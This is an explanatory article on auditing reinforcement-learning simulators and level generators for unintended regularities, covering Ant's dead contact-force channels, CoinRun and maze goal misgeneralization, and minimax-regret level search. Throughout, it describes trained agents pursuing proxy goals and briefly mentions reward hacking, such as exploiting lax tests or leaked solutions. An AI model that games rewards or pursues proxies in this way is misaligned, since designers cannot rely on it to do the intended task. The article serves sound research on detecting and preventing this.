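# Auditing simulators and level generators for hidden regularities before training agents

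## What a hidden invariant is and how an audit can look for one

Reinforcement learning trains software, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, chooses an action, and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. It is usually a neural network, and training adjusts it to increase the total reward. This can take millions of attempts, so engineers mostly do it in a simulator, a program that computes what happens after each action, such as how a robot's leg moves under a given torque.

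An agent that practises in one simulated maze can memorise it. To prevent this, developers write a generator, a program that uses random numbers to produce training worlds or tasks, called levels. A level's content depends on the generator's parameters, such as the size of the maze and the number of obstacles, and on a seed, the number that starts the random number generator. Running the generator again with the same seed and parameters produces the same level.

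Simulators and level generators often contain regularities that their designers did not intend. Such a regularity is a hidden invariant if it holds in all or nearly all of a training environment and an agent can rely on it. Gravity doesn't count, because the designers meant it to hold. Nor does a misspelt label in a file that the agent never reads, because the agent's behaviour can't depend on it. An audit here means a search for hidden invariants by people or programs, ideally before an agent has spent a few million attempts looking for what earns reward.

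### Where hidden invariants sit

Some hidden invariants appear only in the distribution of levels, so each level may be fine on its own. In the CoinRun experiments, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level. An auditor can find this kind of invariant without an agent, by generating ten thousand levels and counting how often features such as the coin appear in each position.

Counting levels doesn't help when the regularity is in the dynamics, the rules the simulator uses to compute the next state from the current one. The same wrong physics can operate in every level, however varied the levels are. One example is a simulated robot that slides along a wall after hitting it, where a real one would stop. To find this kind of regularity, the auditor has to run the simulator and know what should have happened.

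The last place a hidden invariant can occur is in the scoring or in information the agent can access. A test may accept wrong answers, or a coding task may come with a version history that still contains the correct solution. The level and the dynamics can both be right in such cases, so an auditor finds the fault only by asking how an agent could earn the reward without doing the work.

### Why fresh levels do not help

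Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end, and the designers want it to learn to find the goal. If a bug makes the generator put the goal at the right-hand end in 98% of levels, a policy that ignores the goal and runs right will score about 98%.

"Run right" is a proxy, meaning a feature or goal that earns nearly the same reward as the intended one in training but can lead to different behaviour elsewhere. Training gives the agent little incentive to abandon it, because an agent that always finds the goal earns at most two percentage points more. To earn them, the agent must learn to recognise the goal, which is probably harder than learning to always move right.

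The usual safeguard is a held-out test, in which developers train the agent on one set of seeds and measure its score on another. This is a good test for memorisation, since an agent that has memorised a hundred particular levels will do badly on new ones. But the new levels come from the same generator, so 98% of them also have the goal on the right, and a policy of always running right is still expected to score 98%. On 1,000 new levels, it would nearly always score between 97% and 99%. The gap between training and test scores would be about zero, which is what developers hope to see.

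Testing on more levels doesn't change this; it only makes the 98% estimate more precise. The 2% of failures doesn't reveal much either, because a policy that does look for the goal but fails one level in fifty gets the same score. The two policies score differently on a distinguishing level, which is a level where pursuing the proxy earns clearly less true reward than pursuing the intended goal. In the corridor, that is a level with the goal on the left, where the running policy scores zero. Splitting the results by the goal's position exposes the problem immediately, but the auditor has to suspect already that position matters, and a real environment may have hundreds of variables to split by. Watching a few levels is a weak substitute, because the chance that 20 random levels all have the goal on the right is 0.98 to the 20th power, or about two in three.

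If the generator had put the goal on the right every time, sampling more levels would never distinguish the policies. After training, in a building where the goal was equally often at either end, the agent would run competently to the right and be wrong half the time. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a proxy instead of the intended goal.

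### The simplest audit: log everything and see what never moves

The easiest audit can be done without a theory about what might be wrong. An auditor runs the environment for a long time, records the minimum and maximum of every observation channel (each separate number that the agent receives) and every reward term, and lists those whose minimum equals their maximum.

An audit of this kind can catch faults like the one in Ant, a standard benchmark task in reinforcement learning. Ant belongs to Gym, a collection of reinforcement learning environments that OpenAI published in 2016 and that the non-profit Farama Foundation now maintains under the name Gymnasium. It is one of several Gym tasks that simulate walking robots with the physics engine MuJoCo. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* estimates that hundreds if not thousands of academic papers have used these tasks. In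 Ant, a four-legged robot has to move forward by applying torque to eight joints. In the older versions, the agent receives 111 numbers: 27 for positions and velocities, and 84 for contact forces, six for each of 14 bodies in the model.

The GitHub user pratikac reported in June 2019, in *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3*, that the last 84 numbers were always zero, although some should have been nonzero because the ant was standing on the ground. The likely cause is a change in MuJoCo 2.0, released in October 2018. According to the changelog on *mujoco.org*, the engine stopped calling one of its functions by default, so users who wanted the external contact forces had to call it themselves. Ant reads those forces. The robot's joints still moved, and only the force readings were affected.

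The fault was still present almost three years later, when JamesKCS (2022), in *Contact forces are still zero in Ant-v2*, ran 10 million steps of random actions without getting a single non-zero contact value. JamesKCS then posted a short script that did the audit described above by keeping a running minimum and maximum for each channel. The maintainers had closed earlier reports of the same problem. The fault depended on the installation, and another user in the same thread found that the development version of Gym gave all zeros while the released package worked. The Farama Foundation's *Ant* page still carries a warning that contact forces may always be zero in Ant-v3 and earlier when used with mujoco-py (the library that connects Python to MuJoCo) versions above 2.0.

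The zeros also reached the reward. Ant's reward adds a bonus for staying healthy (roughly, for keeping the torso at a sensible height) and a bonus for moving forward, then subtracts a cost for large actions and a cost for contact:

contact cost = 0.0005 × (sum of the squared contact forces, each clipped to between −1 and 1)

When every force is zero, this cost is zero too, so the agent can stamp as hard as it likes without losing reward. Even with all 84 readings at their limits, the cost would be only 0.042 per step, against a health bonus of 1 per step, so a plot of total reward would hardly have shown the difference.

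A second, less visible effect is on the network's weights. In an ordinary neural network, the training signal for a weight on an input is proportional to that input, so weights on a channel that always reads zero get no signal from the reward and stay close to their random initial values. Someone who later moved the trained policy to a library version with working contact forces would feed nonzero values through those random weights. One user in the 2019 thread also pointed out that results under different MuJoCo versions weren't comparable, and that the faulty version might even be the harder task, since the agent had less information.

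A single reward term can get stuck at one value. The Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* page, which covers a two-legged relative of Ant, lists a bug in version 4 that made the contact cost always zero; version 5 restored it. Version 5 of both Humanoid and Ant also corrected the health bonus, which the older code had given on every step whether or not the robot was healthy. Logging each reward term separately would have exposed both problems. PyTorch's *Things to consider when debugging RL* similarly recommends tracking statistics for each component of the reward and also watching the agent, since a learning curve can hide a bug or an exploit.

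A person still needs to judge each flagged constant. When JamesKCS ran the script for a million steps under MuJoCo 1.5, where the forces worked, 54 of the 84 contact channels had nonzero values and 30 stayed at zero. Six of those 30 belong to the "worldbody", the fixed frame of the simulation, and are zero by design. The Farama Foundation dropped them from the observation in version 5 because they gave the agent no useful information. The other 24 belong to the segments where the four legs join the torso. Perhaps those segments carry no contact load in ordinary movement, but the log isn't enough to confirm this.

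An auditor can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a constant that is caused by a fault. AntMaze puts the same robot in a maze and rewards it for reaching a goal. Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* for September 2023 describe a fault in one AntMaze setting. The program moved the goal before calculating the reward, so the reward was zero even when the ant had reached the goal. An auditor using random actions would have seen a constant zero and considered it normal, because an ant moving at random rarely reaches the goal. To expose the fault, the auditor needs a successful run, for example one where the robot is placed on the goal by hand.

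A log of each variable's minimum and maximum can miss a regularity. In the corridor, the goal's position takes two values, left and right, so the log would show that it varies but not that the split is 98 to 2. A table of how often each value occurs would show the split, but it would still miss a regularity between two variables that each vary freely, such as a goal that may appear anywhere but always next to a red door.

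### What automatic environment checkers test

Reinforcement learning libraries come with programs that check a new environment before training, but these programs don't test for problems like 84 dead channels.

TorchRL, a library built on PyTorch, has a function that PyTorch's *check_env_specs* describes as a sanity check. The function builds a dummy record from the data format that the environment declares, runs the environment for a few random steps, and compares the real record with the dummy. In an earlier release of the source code, it runs three steps and sets every value in both records to zero before comparing them, so only names, shapes and data types can differ. It then checks that the final step falls inside the declared range. For Ant, that range runs from minus infinity to infinity, so a value of zero passes.

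Gymnasium's own checker tests randomness more thoroughly. *Source code for gymnasium.utils.env_checker*, by Raffin, Terry and Towers, resets the environment twice with the seed 123 and requires the same first observation both times. It then resets the environment with the seed 456 and requires only that the random number generator's internal state be different, so the observation may be identical. A level generator that seeded its random number generator correctly but then ignored it and produced the same level every time would pass this test. A dead channel would also pass, because it is perfectly reproducible. The checker does warn about observation ranges that extend to infinity, so a user who ran it on Ant could get a warning unrelated to the fault.

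The other common checks are similar. Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.env_checker* checks types, shapes and bounds, and takes ten random steps to look for infinite or undefined values. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a "smoke test" of 100 random steps, which confirms that observations stay inside the declared space. It also warns that a broken environment "can still produce a beautiful learning curve" if the reward leaks information about the future.

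The checkers do their job, which is to make sure that an environment and a training program can exchange data. An environment with the wrong format will crash a run or quietly corrupt it. But the checkers compare the environment with its own declaration, and the declaration has no field for whether a number should change. Adding that field would be easy, and checking it would have caught the problem with the contact forces in the first few hundred steps.

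More ambitious automatic checks test the physics itself. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (2026) detects faults in the dynamics using quantities such as energy, which should obey known laws as a simulated system moves. These are invariants in the physicist's sense, and they are intended. The detection results came from faults that the researchers had planted, so they also ran the method on 350 pairs of real releases of Gym, Gymnasium and the MuJoCo bindings, across eleven environments. The dynamics were unchanged throughout. All 275 pairs from the simpler classic-control tasks matched bit for bit, and differences in the non-chaotic MuJoCo tasks were no larger than about 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error. This is reassuring about accidental changes between releases, but the comparison cannot reveal a regularity that has been there since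 the first release, because it would be the same in both releases of every pair.

### Methods that test what an agent depends on

The remaining methods mostly start from behaviour. In an intervention test, the auditor changes one variable and holds the rest fixed, such as by moving the corridor's goal to the left in an otherwise identical level, to see whether the agent's behaviour depends on it. A partial-input baseline is a model trained with part of its input removed. If a model that is never shown the goal still scores 98%, little of the task requires seeing the goal. Adversarial level search uses a program to look for levels where the agent does badly, instead of sampling levels at random, so it can find a left-hand goal that the generator almost never produces. For a real-world comparison, the auditor runs the same policy in a physical corridor and checks whether the simulator predicted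 the result.

An attack agent is a model told to earn the reward without doing the task. Any exploit it reports needs to be confirmed. For coding tasks, *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) does this by executing the exploit and comparing it with the accepted fix. Review of training records comes last, because it means reading what agents did while they trained. *Avalon-M1* (2026) continued this review throughout a large training run, even though its environments had already been audited.

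## CoinRun: a coin that is always at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game that researchers at OpenAI wrote to measure how well agents perform on levels they did not see in training. The agent controls a character who starts at the far left of a two-dimensional level and has to get past pits, saws and moving enemies to reach a coin. The coin is at the far right of every level, and collecting it gives the only reward.

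Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues introduced CoinRun in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) because researchers usually tested agents on the environments they had trained them on, which shows little about whether an agent has learned anything general. CoinRun's generator can turn any of 2³² seeds (about four billion) into a level. It first draws a difficulty from 1 to 3, which influences how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles appear. The agent receives only a 64-by-64-pixel image centred on its character.

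### What the split by seed measured

The team trained agents on sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and one more agent on a fresh level at every attempt. They then tested all of them on levels from new seeds. With the better of two network designs, the agents solved these shares of levels:

| Training levels | Solved in training | Solved on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
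| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| A fresh level every time | 98.1% | 98.3% |

The agent trained on 100 levels had clearly memorised a lot, and by 16,000 levels the gap had almost closed. But, as in the corridor, the new levels shared the generator's regularity, so the coin was always at the right-hand end. An agent that ignored the coin and just ran right and stayed alive could have produced the results in the bottom row.

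Cobbe and colleagues stated the coin's position in their description of the game, and the end of the level is an ordinary place for it in a platform game. But this placement meant that agents didn't need the coin to know where to go, which nobody seems to have intended. The same paper includes a harder variant, CoinRun-Platforms, with several coins scattered at random. The team used it to measure overfitting in a game that requires exploration, and didn't test what the original agents were pursuing.

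OpenAI then made CoinRun the first of 16 games in the Procgen Benchmark. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) listed high diversity among their design criteria and described what the generator controls in each game. For CoinRun, they listed platform sections, crates and obstacles, but not the coin. The goal's location varies between levels in some of the other games, as with the exit in Miner, but Ninja has a mushroom at the end of the level, like CoinRun's coin.

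In an appendix experiment, the team trained a policy with its observations masked to find out what score was trivially achievable. In CoinRun, this policy earned 5 points out of a possible 10, so it was getting the coin about half the time without seeing anything. This was another clue that the coin's position was fixed, but it would have been weak evidence on its own, because the masked policy earned 4 out of 10 in Maze, where the goal's position varies. Masking only the coin would have been a more direct test.

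### Moving the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard training algorithm, to train an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end of each level. They then tested the agent on levels where the coin was at a random reachable spot. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

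This behaviour also fits a proxy other than "move right": the agent might have been heading for the tall wall that closes every level. To tell the two apart, the team made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right.

PPO trains an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimate was highest when the character was touching the wall, before it had passed through. In a comparison of 950 images, the estimate rose at the end of a level whether or not a coin was visible there. So the actor and the critic had learned different proxies from the same training, neither of which was the coin.

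An earlier and very careful study of a CoinRun agent hadn't reported any of this. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Jacob Hilton and colleagues (2020) traced which parts of the picture raised or lowered a network's estimate of success. They found a component that responded to coins, and once saw the estimate jump from 95% to 98% because the network had mistaken a background shape next to a wall for a coin. They also remarked that the generator randomises only the layout of each level. But in their levels the coin was always at the end, close to the wall, so a response to coins in the network didn't show that the agent would go and look for one. Langosco's team later ran this same published network on levels with the coin moved, and it ran past the coin too. (The test levels came from a slightly different version of the game, so this comparison is less clean than the main experiment.)

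### A formal definition

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as an agent earning little of the reward its designers intended in a new environment because it acts capably as if to maximise some other reward. This definition excludes agents that earn little reward because they have simply become incompetent.

The formal version compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, meaning the sequence of states and actions that the policy produces. One explanation is that τ came from an "agent" pursuing some reward function. The other is that it came from a "device", a fixed rule that maps observations to actions without any goal. Each explanation gets a probability by averaging over the possibilities:

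p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) · η_dev(d)

Here η_agt(R) is the prior weight of reward function R, and η_dev(d) is the prior weight of device d. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the test environment is low and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average over its trajectories there. We can then use Bayes' rule to infer which goal the policy is probably pursuing, since the probability of R given τ is proportional to p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R).

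The team checked the definition on a 20-by-20 grid with scripted trajectories. When the path still led to the goal's old position after the goal had moved, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced the path. The probability was 0.07 for a random path, which imitated a policy that had lost its competence.

The researchers could list every possible goal on the grid because each accessible square was one. Nobody can write such a list for CoinRun, and the researchers acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments. For CoinRun, they instead proposed a likely proxy and watched whether the agent followed it.

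### Reaching the coin and aiming for it

An agent that runs through a level will hit some coins by accident. Langosco and colleagues therefore estimated, as a baseline, how often an agent would pass through the coin's position if the coin were invisible. Their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than this baseline, even when every training level had the coin at the end.

In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them. An untrained policy that picked at random between moving right, jumping right, and pressing down and right collected it in 55.50%, so the agent's rate is weak evidence that it was aiming for the coin.

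With so many levels, a difference of 3.63 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. Armstrong and colleagues think it could plausibly come from skill at staying alive, since an agent that avoids enemies and doesn't get stuck will pass more coins. They also recorded the agent repeatedly jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. So the trained agent's 59 points are only about four more than blind running achieves, and even that difference may have nothing to do with the coin.

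Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind replicated the result with a better control in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). They compared the trained agent's reward when the coin was visible with its reward when the coin was invisible, and the two were nearly identical. Because the same agent, with the same skill at dodging enemies, played in both conditions, the comparison isolates the effect of seeing the coin. The replication also used a different training algorithm and a network with memory, and it averaged over ten training runs, so the original result wasn't a quirk of one set-up.

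Armstrong and colleagues' study mainly aimed to present a remedy called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). After ordinary training, their agent explored 50 levels with moved coins, without receiving any reward, and saved the images from the first 50 steps of each. ACE compared these images with the training data and produced two hypotheses, that the reward had been for reaching the right-hand end or for reaching the coin. A person chose one, and after another 100,000 steps of training on it, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels. A version that pursued the average of the two hypotheses, with no human choice, collected it in 65.42%.

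These are real gains over 55.50%. ACE's most interesting step for an audit was proposing the two candidate goals itself, but it did so from levels in which somebody had already moved the coin. The algorithm is proprietary, and the paper doesn't explain how it forms its hypotheses.

### How much variation is enough

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on mixtures of ordinary levels and levels with randomly placed coins. When just 2% of the training levels had a random coin, the agents went for the coin far more reliably in the test, and larger shares helped further. This is a bigger effect than the corridor example suggested, where 2% of left-hand goals looked like a weak incentive to learn anything new. Part of the reason may be the length of training. Cobbe's agents met about two million levels in 256 million steps, and at that rate a run of 200 million steps would include roughly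 30,000 attempts with a randomly placed coin.

Shah and colleagues instead varied how far the coin could be from the end of the level. Their generator could place it anywhere between a chosen point and the end, in steps of 10% of the level's length. An agent trained with coins only in the rightmost 20% learned to collect coins anywhere. The coin only had to be somewhere other than the very end often enough that running to the end was no longer a reliable way to get it.

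Other settings may need more than 2%. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) studied language-model agents that learned to call a tool because of a superficial cue in the prompt, whether or not the task needed the tool. The shortcut largely disappeared only when the correlation between cue and task fell below about 80%, so the agents would probably have kept relying on a cue that was right 98% of the time. In Langosco and colleagues' own work, a maze agent that had learned to go to one corner kept using location as a proxy until the goal was placed across quite a large range of positions.

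### Colour, shape and keys

The coin experiment tested whether the agent pursued an object or a position. Langosco and colleagues designed another test in which position could not guide the agent. They trained an agent in mazes to reach a yellow diagonal line at a random location, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent chose the yellow gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem).

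The agent was pursuing the wrong goal if the designers wanted it to collect lines, but not if they wanted it to collect yellow things. The training levels didn't distinguish between these goals, because colour and shape always went together.

An auditor also can't assume that agents usually choose by colour. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes, then offered them pairs of objects, including colours and shapes they had never seen. Shape tended to influence the agents' choices more than colour did. The two experiments used different mazes, objects and networks, and it isn't clear which difference matters.

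In the remaining design, Keys and Chests, the proxy is only partly correlated with reward. The agent moves through a maze, collects keys and earns a reward for each chest it opens. Opening a chest uses up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so finding keys was the main limit on reward and almost every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of an attempt trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it was already carrying.

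The regularity here is the ratio of keys to chests. Both could appear in many places, so a table of their positions would not have shown a problem.

### Who names the variable

An intervention test like moving the coin gives a clear answer and takes little compute. Each of Langosco and colleagues' training runs took about 30 hours on one graphics processor, and after that the test only required running the agent on altered levels. Because the test needs a trained agent, an auditor who wants to check a generator before the main training run has to train a pilot agent first. The auditor also has to work out what to alter by some other means.

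AI safety researchers had argued for years that an agent could learn a proxy for its reward, and Langosco's team set out to demonstrate this. One member, Lee Sharkey, conceived the CoinRun test. The keys-and-chests experiment came from a 2019 proposal by Matthew Barnett.

An auditor would probably have found the regularity in the coin's position most quickly by reading the generator's specification. The auditor could list every object in the game, cross out those whose position the generator randomises, and move each of the others in turn. CoinRun has few objects, and the coin would have been near the top of the list. Logging the generator's internal variables would have revealed the pattern only if someone computed the distance from the coin to the end of the level, because levels differ in length and the coin's horizontal coordinate changes from level to level. Logging the agent's observations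 would have helped even less, since they are pixels and the picture moves with the character.

Testing fixed features is harder in a larger environment. An environment with 200 of them has 200 single features to vary but 19,900 pairs, and pairs matter because a ratio such as keys to chests involves two features. Shah and colleagues say that a core difficulty is anticipating all the relevant kinds of diversity, and that some features of the world stay fixed throughout any training. They proposed measuring what fraction of such features cause goal misgeneralization when they change. An auditor could use that fraction to estimate whether 2 or 50 of the 200 features are likely to cause it.

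Research on Procgen in 2025 and 2026 doesn't appear to have automated the choice. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which used similar grid worlds, relies on the researchers to name both the true goal and the proxy when sorting levels for its experiments. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025), which used Atari games, calls methods for automatically detecting and correcting spurious correlations "still underexplored".

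Brown and Young come closest, with a method that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. It represents those preferences with a few numbers and simulates how training would change them. An auditor could use such predictions to decide which features to test first. But Brown and Young chose the features, colour and shape, by hand, and a model built on those two could not predict that an agent would learn to run to the right.

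## Maze levels: searching for layouts that tell two goals apart

In CoinRun, somebody had to think of moving the coin. A program could instead search for levels where the agent gets much less reward than it could, leaving people to work out what those levels have in common. Researchers have mostly studied this kind of search in small mazes, including one where a mouse has to find cheese.

### Cheese in one corner

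The maze is another Procgen game. Langosco and colleagues, following an idea from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, changed its generator so that the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere after training, their agent ignored it and went to the corner. They then trained more agents with the cheese at a random spot in a square region around that corner, and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but agents still used location as a proxy unless the region was "quite large", and the team didn't give a threshold.

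Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked more closely at 15 of these agents, whose regions ranged from 1 by 1 to 15 by 15 squares. The two agents with the smallest regions didn't pursue cheese outside the top-right 5-by-5 squares. The agent with a 5-by-5 region reached the cheese 71.4% of the time in 5,239 mazes where the cheese lay outside its region and the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner.

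The farther the cheese was from the corner, the less likely the agent was to go for it, even after the researchers allowed for the distance from the mouse to the cheese. The same was true of every agent they checked with a region between 3 by 3 and 15 by 15, although a 15-by-15 region covers 36% of the 25-by-25 grid. By contrast, Shah and colleagues' CoinRun agent learned to collect coins anywhere after seeing them only in the last 20% of a level, so the amount of variation that is enough in one game is a poor guide to how much another needs. The maze results are correlations, so they don't prove that the corner itself attracted the agents.

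### Regret and distinguishing levels

Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out a theory of when training permits such a proxy, in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They treat a level as a set of parameters θ, such as the positions of the walls, the mouse and the cheese. A policy π has an expected return in each level, which is its average total reward when later rewards count slightly less:

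V(π; θ) = average of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at each step, and γ is a number just below 1. If reaching the cheese gives a reward of 1 and γ is 0.999, a mouse that gets there in 20 steps has a return of 0.999¹⁹, or about 0.98.

A policy's regret is how far its return falls short of the best that any policy could achieve in the same level:

G(π; θ) = (best possible return in θ) − V(π; θ)

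If the cheese is 20 steps away and the mouse sits in the corner until time runs out, its regret is 0.98. If walls cut the cheese off, the regret is zero, because no policy could have done better.

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. For instance, when the cheese is in the corner, the shortest path to the cheese is also the shortest path to the corner. A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy gets a true return more than C below the best possible. In the theory, the share of C-distinguishing levels rises from α in training to β in deployment, and all other levels are non-distinguishing. The worrying case is when α is near 0 and β is near 1.

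### Why average return permits the proxy

Ordinary training tries to maximise average return over the levels that the generator produces, but never does so perfectly. Let ε be the optimization error, meaning how far below the best possible average the final policy may fall. By the first theorem, if all returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and α ≤ ε, then some policy comes within ε of the best average return in training, but pursues the proxy optimally in deployment and falls more than βC short of the best true return there.

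The proof constructs this policy. It pursues the proxy in every level, and in distinguishing levels it does so in a way that loses more than C. In training it loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss is at most α, within the allowed error. In deployment it loses more than C on a share β of levels, so its average loss is more than βC.

For example, suppose the best possible return is 1 in every level, and a mouse that always goes to the corner earns 1 when the cheese is there and 0 otherwise. If the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of training levels, the mouse averages 0.99, and with ε = 0.02, training can stop at that point. If the cheese is elsewhere in 90% of deployment levels, the same mouse averages 0.10.

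The theorem doesn't predict that training will find this policy, since a policy of going for the cheese would also pass. The result depends on which policy the network learns most easily.

### Why worst-case regret rules it out

The alternative is to choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret. We can picture this objective, called minimax expected regret, as a game in which an adversary sees the policy and picks the levels where its regret is highest. By the second theorem, any policy within ε of the best score in this game has an average true return in deployment within ε of the best possible, whatever α and β are.

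The proof has three steps:

1. The theorem assumes that the agent can see the whole level. One policy could then act optimally in every level, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero.
2. A policy within ε of this has a regret of at most ε, even on the adversary's choice of levels.
3. The average regret over the deployment levels can't exceed the worst case, so it is also at most ε.

In the example, the adversary picks only mazes with the cheese away from the corner. It can do this even though these distinguishing levels made up only 1% of the generator's output, because it doesn't have to match the generator's proportions. The corner-seeking mouse then has a regret of 1, far above the permitted 0.02. A policy that passes must average at least 0.98 in deployment.

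If the adversary's choice can fall short of the true worst case by η, the bound becomes ε + η. In the example, the guaranteed return would be only 0.68 if η were 0.3, and there would be no guarantee if the adversary never found a maze with the cheese elsewhere.

The bound also weakens when the agent can't see the whole level. If two levels look identical but require opposite first moves, no policy has zero regret in both. Minimax regret then gives the agent no reason to reduce its regret on other levels below this unavoidable amount.

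Return is lowest in levels where the cheese is unreachable, so an adversary that searches for low return tends to select levels that teach the agent nothing. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this, the cheese was unreachable in around 80% of the levels the adversary selected for most training mixes, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels with cheese in the corner. The agents performed poorly even in ordinary levels.

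### The search as an algorithm

No program can check every maze, so practical methods only approximate the adversary. Michael Dennis and colleagues proposed the regret-based approach in 2020, as a form of what they call unsupervised environment design. A common version, prioritized level replay, works as follows:

1. Generate a batch of new levels and run the current policy in them.
2. Estimate the policy's regret in each level.
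3. Keep the levels with the highest estimates in a store of fixed size (4,096 levels in the cheese experiments).
4. Regularly draw levels from the store, train the policy on them, and update their estimates.

Replay can only keep levels that the generator produces. The ACCEL method also randomly edits the stored levels, for example by removing a wall or moving the mouse, and estimates the regret of each edited level.

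Another approach trains a second network to build the levels. In an experiment in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), such a network starts with an empty 5-by-5 grid, makes ten placements of objects such as walls, lava and monsters, and then chooses where to put the goal and the agent. Because the network chooses the goal's position, it isn't bound by a generator rule that always puts the goal in the same corner.

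The second step is difficult because regret depends on the best possible return, which is usually unknown. For a small maze, a shortest-path algorithm can calculate that return exactly. Otherwise, developers can estimate regret by training a second agent and taking the difference between the two agents' returns, or by subtracting the policy's current return from its highest return so far in that level.

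Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, describe faults in the usual estimates of regret. An estimate based on the highest past return needs at least one good run, which is unlikely in the hardest levels. Another, positive value loss, averages the moments when the agent does better than it expected, although the aim is to find levels where it does badly. Their measure, maximised negative advantage, is based on moments when the agent's prospects got worse. The agent's predictions can be too optimistic about impossible levels, so the researchers set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved.

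That rule would cause trouble in an audit. A mouse that always goes to the corner may never reach the cheese in a particular maze. Its true regret there is close to 1, but its estimated regret is zero because its highest past return and current return are both zero. Mead and colleagues' measure would also give zero. Neither measure can distinguish this maze from one where the cheese is walled off. This is less of a problem during training, because an agent that still acts partly at random will sometimes stumble on the cheese.

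### Results in three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three 13-by-13 mazes, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with 0% and 100% for comparison. In the first maze, the cheese was usually in the top left corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish, and the proxy goal was to reach the dish. The third was a version of Keys and Chests in which most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. The researchers trained agents for 200 million steps in the first two mazes and 400 million in the third, then tested them on 256 distinguishing levels.

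In the corner and key mazes, agents trained on randomly sampled levels (which roboticists call domain randomization) pursued the proxy until about 10% of levels were distinguishing. In the dish maze, 1% was enough. The agents that pursued the proxy still did well in ordinary levels and reached the corner or the dish competently, so they hadn't simply failed to learn. In CoinRun, randomizing the coin's position in 2% of levels had made a large difference, so that figure doesn't carry over to other games.

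Regret-based search usually needed far fewer distinguishing levels. In the corner maze, every version worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some worked at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret was the strongest combination and worked in all three mazes at every share above zero, including 1 in 100,000. It did so even though the researchers had restricted its edits to the walls, the mouse's starting position and, in the key maze, the positions of keys and chests, so it could copy and vary a distinguishing level but not create one from an ordinary level.

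Longer training was a poor substitute for the search. In the dish maze, ordinary training at a share of 0.1% gradually stopped producing the proxy after 200 million steps, as the first theorem would suggest if longer training reduces ε. But at lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps didn't match what most of the search methods achieved in 200 million. The search uses more computing time per training step, and a run in the corner maze took about 80 minutes with the search and 40 without it.

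Every method except ACCEL with exact regret stopped working when the share of distinguishing levels was too low. In the key maze, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than random sampling. This is probably because chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so the agent rarely got a high return there by chance and the regret estimate stayed too low. ACCEL's more flexible search then followed the bad estimates further than simple replay did.

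Some agents that did well on average had blind spots. The team made 122 versions of one corner-maze layout, changing only the position of the cheese. Agents trained with the stronger methods reached the cheese in more of these positions, but agents trained with certain methods still failed when it was in particular squares. An auditor who sees the agent reach the cheese in one new position therefore learns little about the other 121.

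The dish results also depend on how many times the agent's input included the dish's position. The team had included it six times and the cheese's position once, to make the agent more likely to pursue the proxy. When they included each position once, all the methods were fairly resistant to the proxy, even at small shares.

### Larger mazes and learned designers

Random sampling becomes less useful as levels grow. Mead and colleagues added a key and a locked door to a standard maze. In nearly all the random training mazes, the mouse can reach the goal without using the door, so it can ignore the key and treat the door as another wall. The agent then fails in the few mazes where the door blocks the only route.

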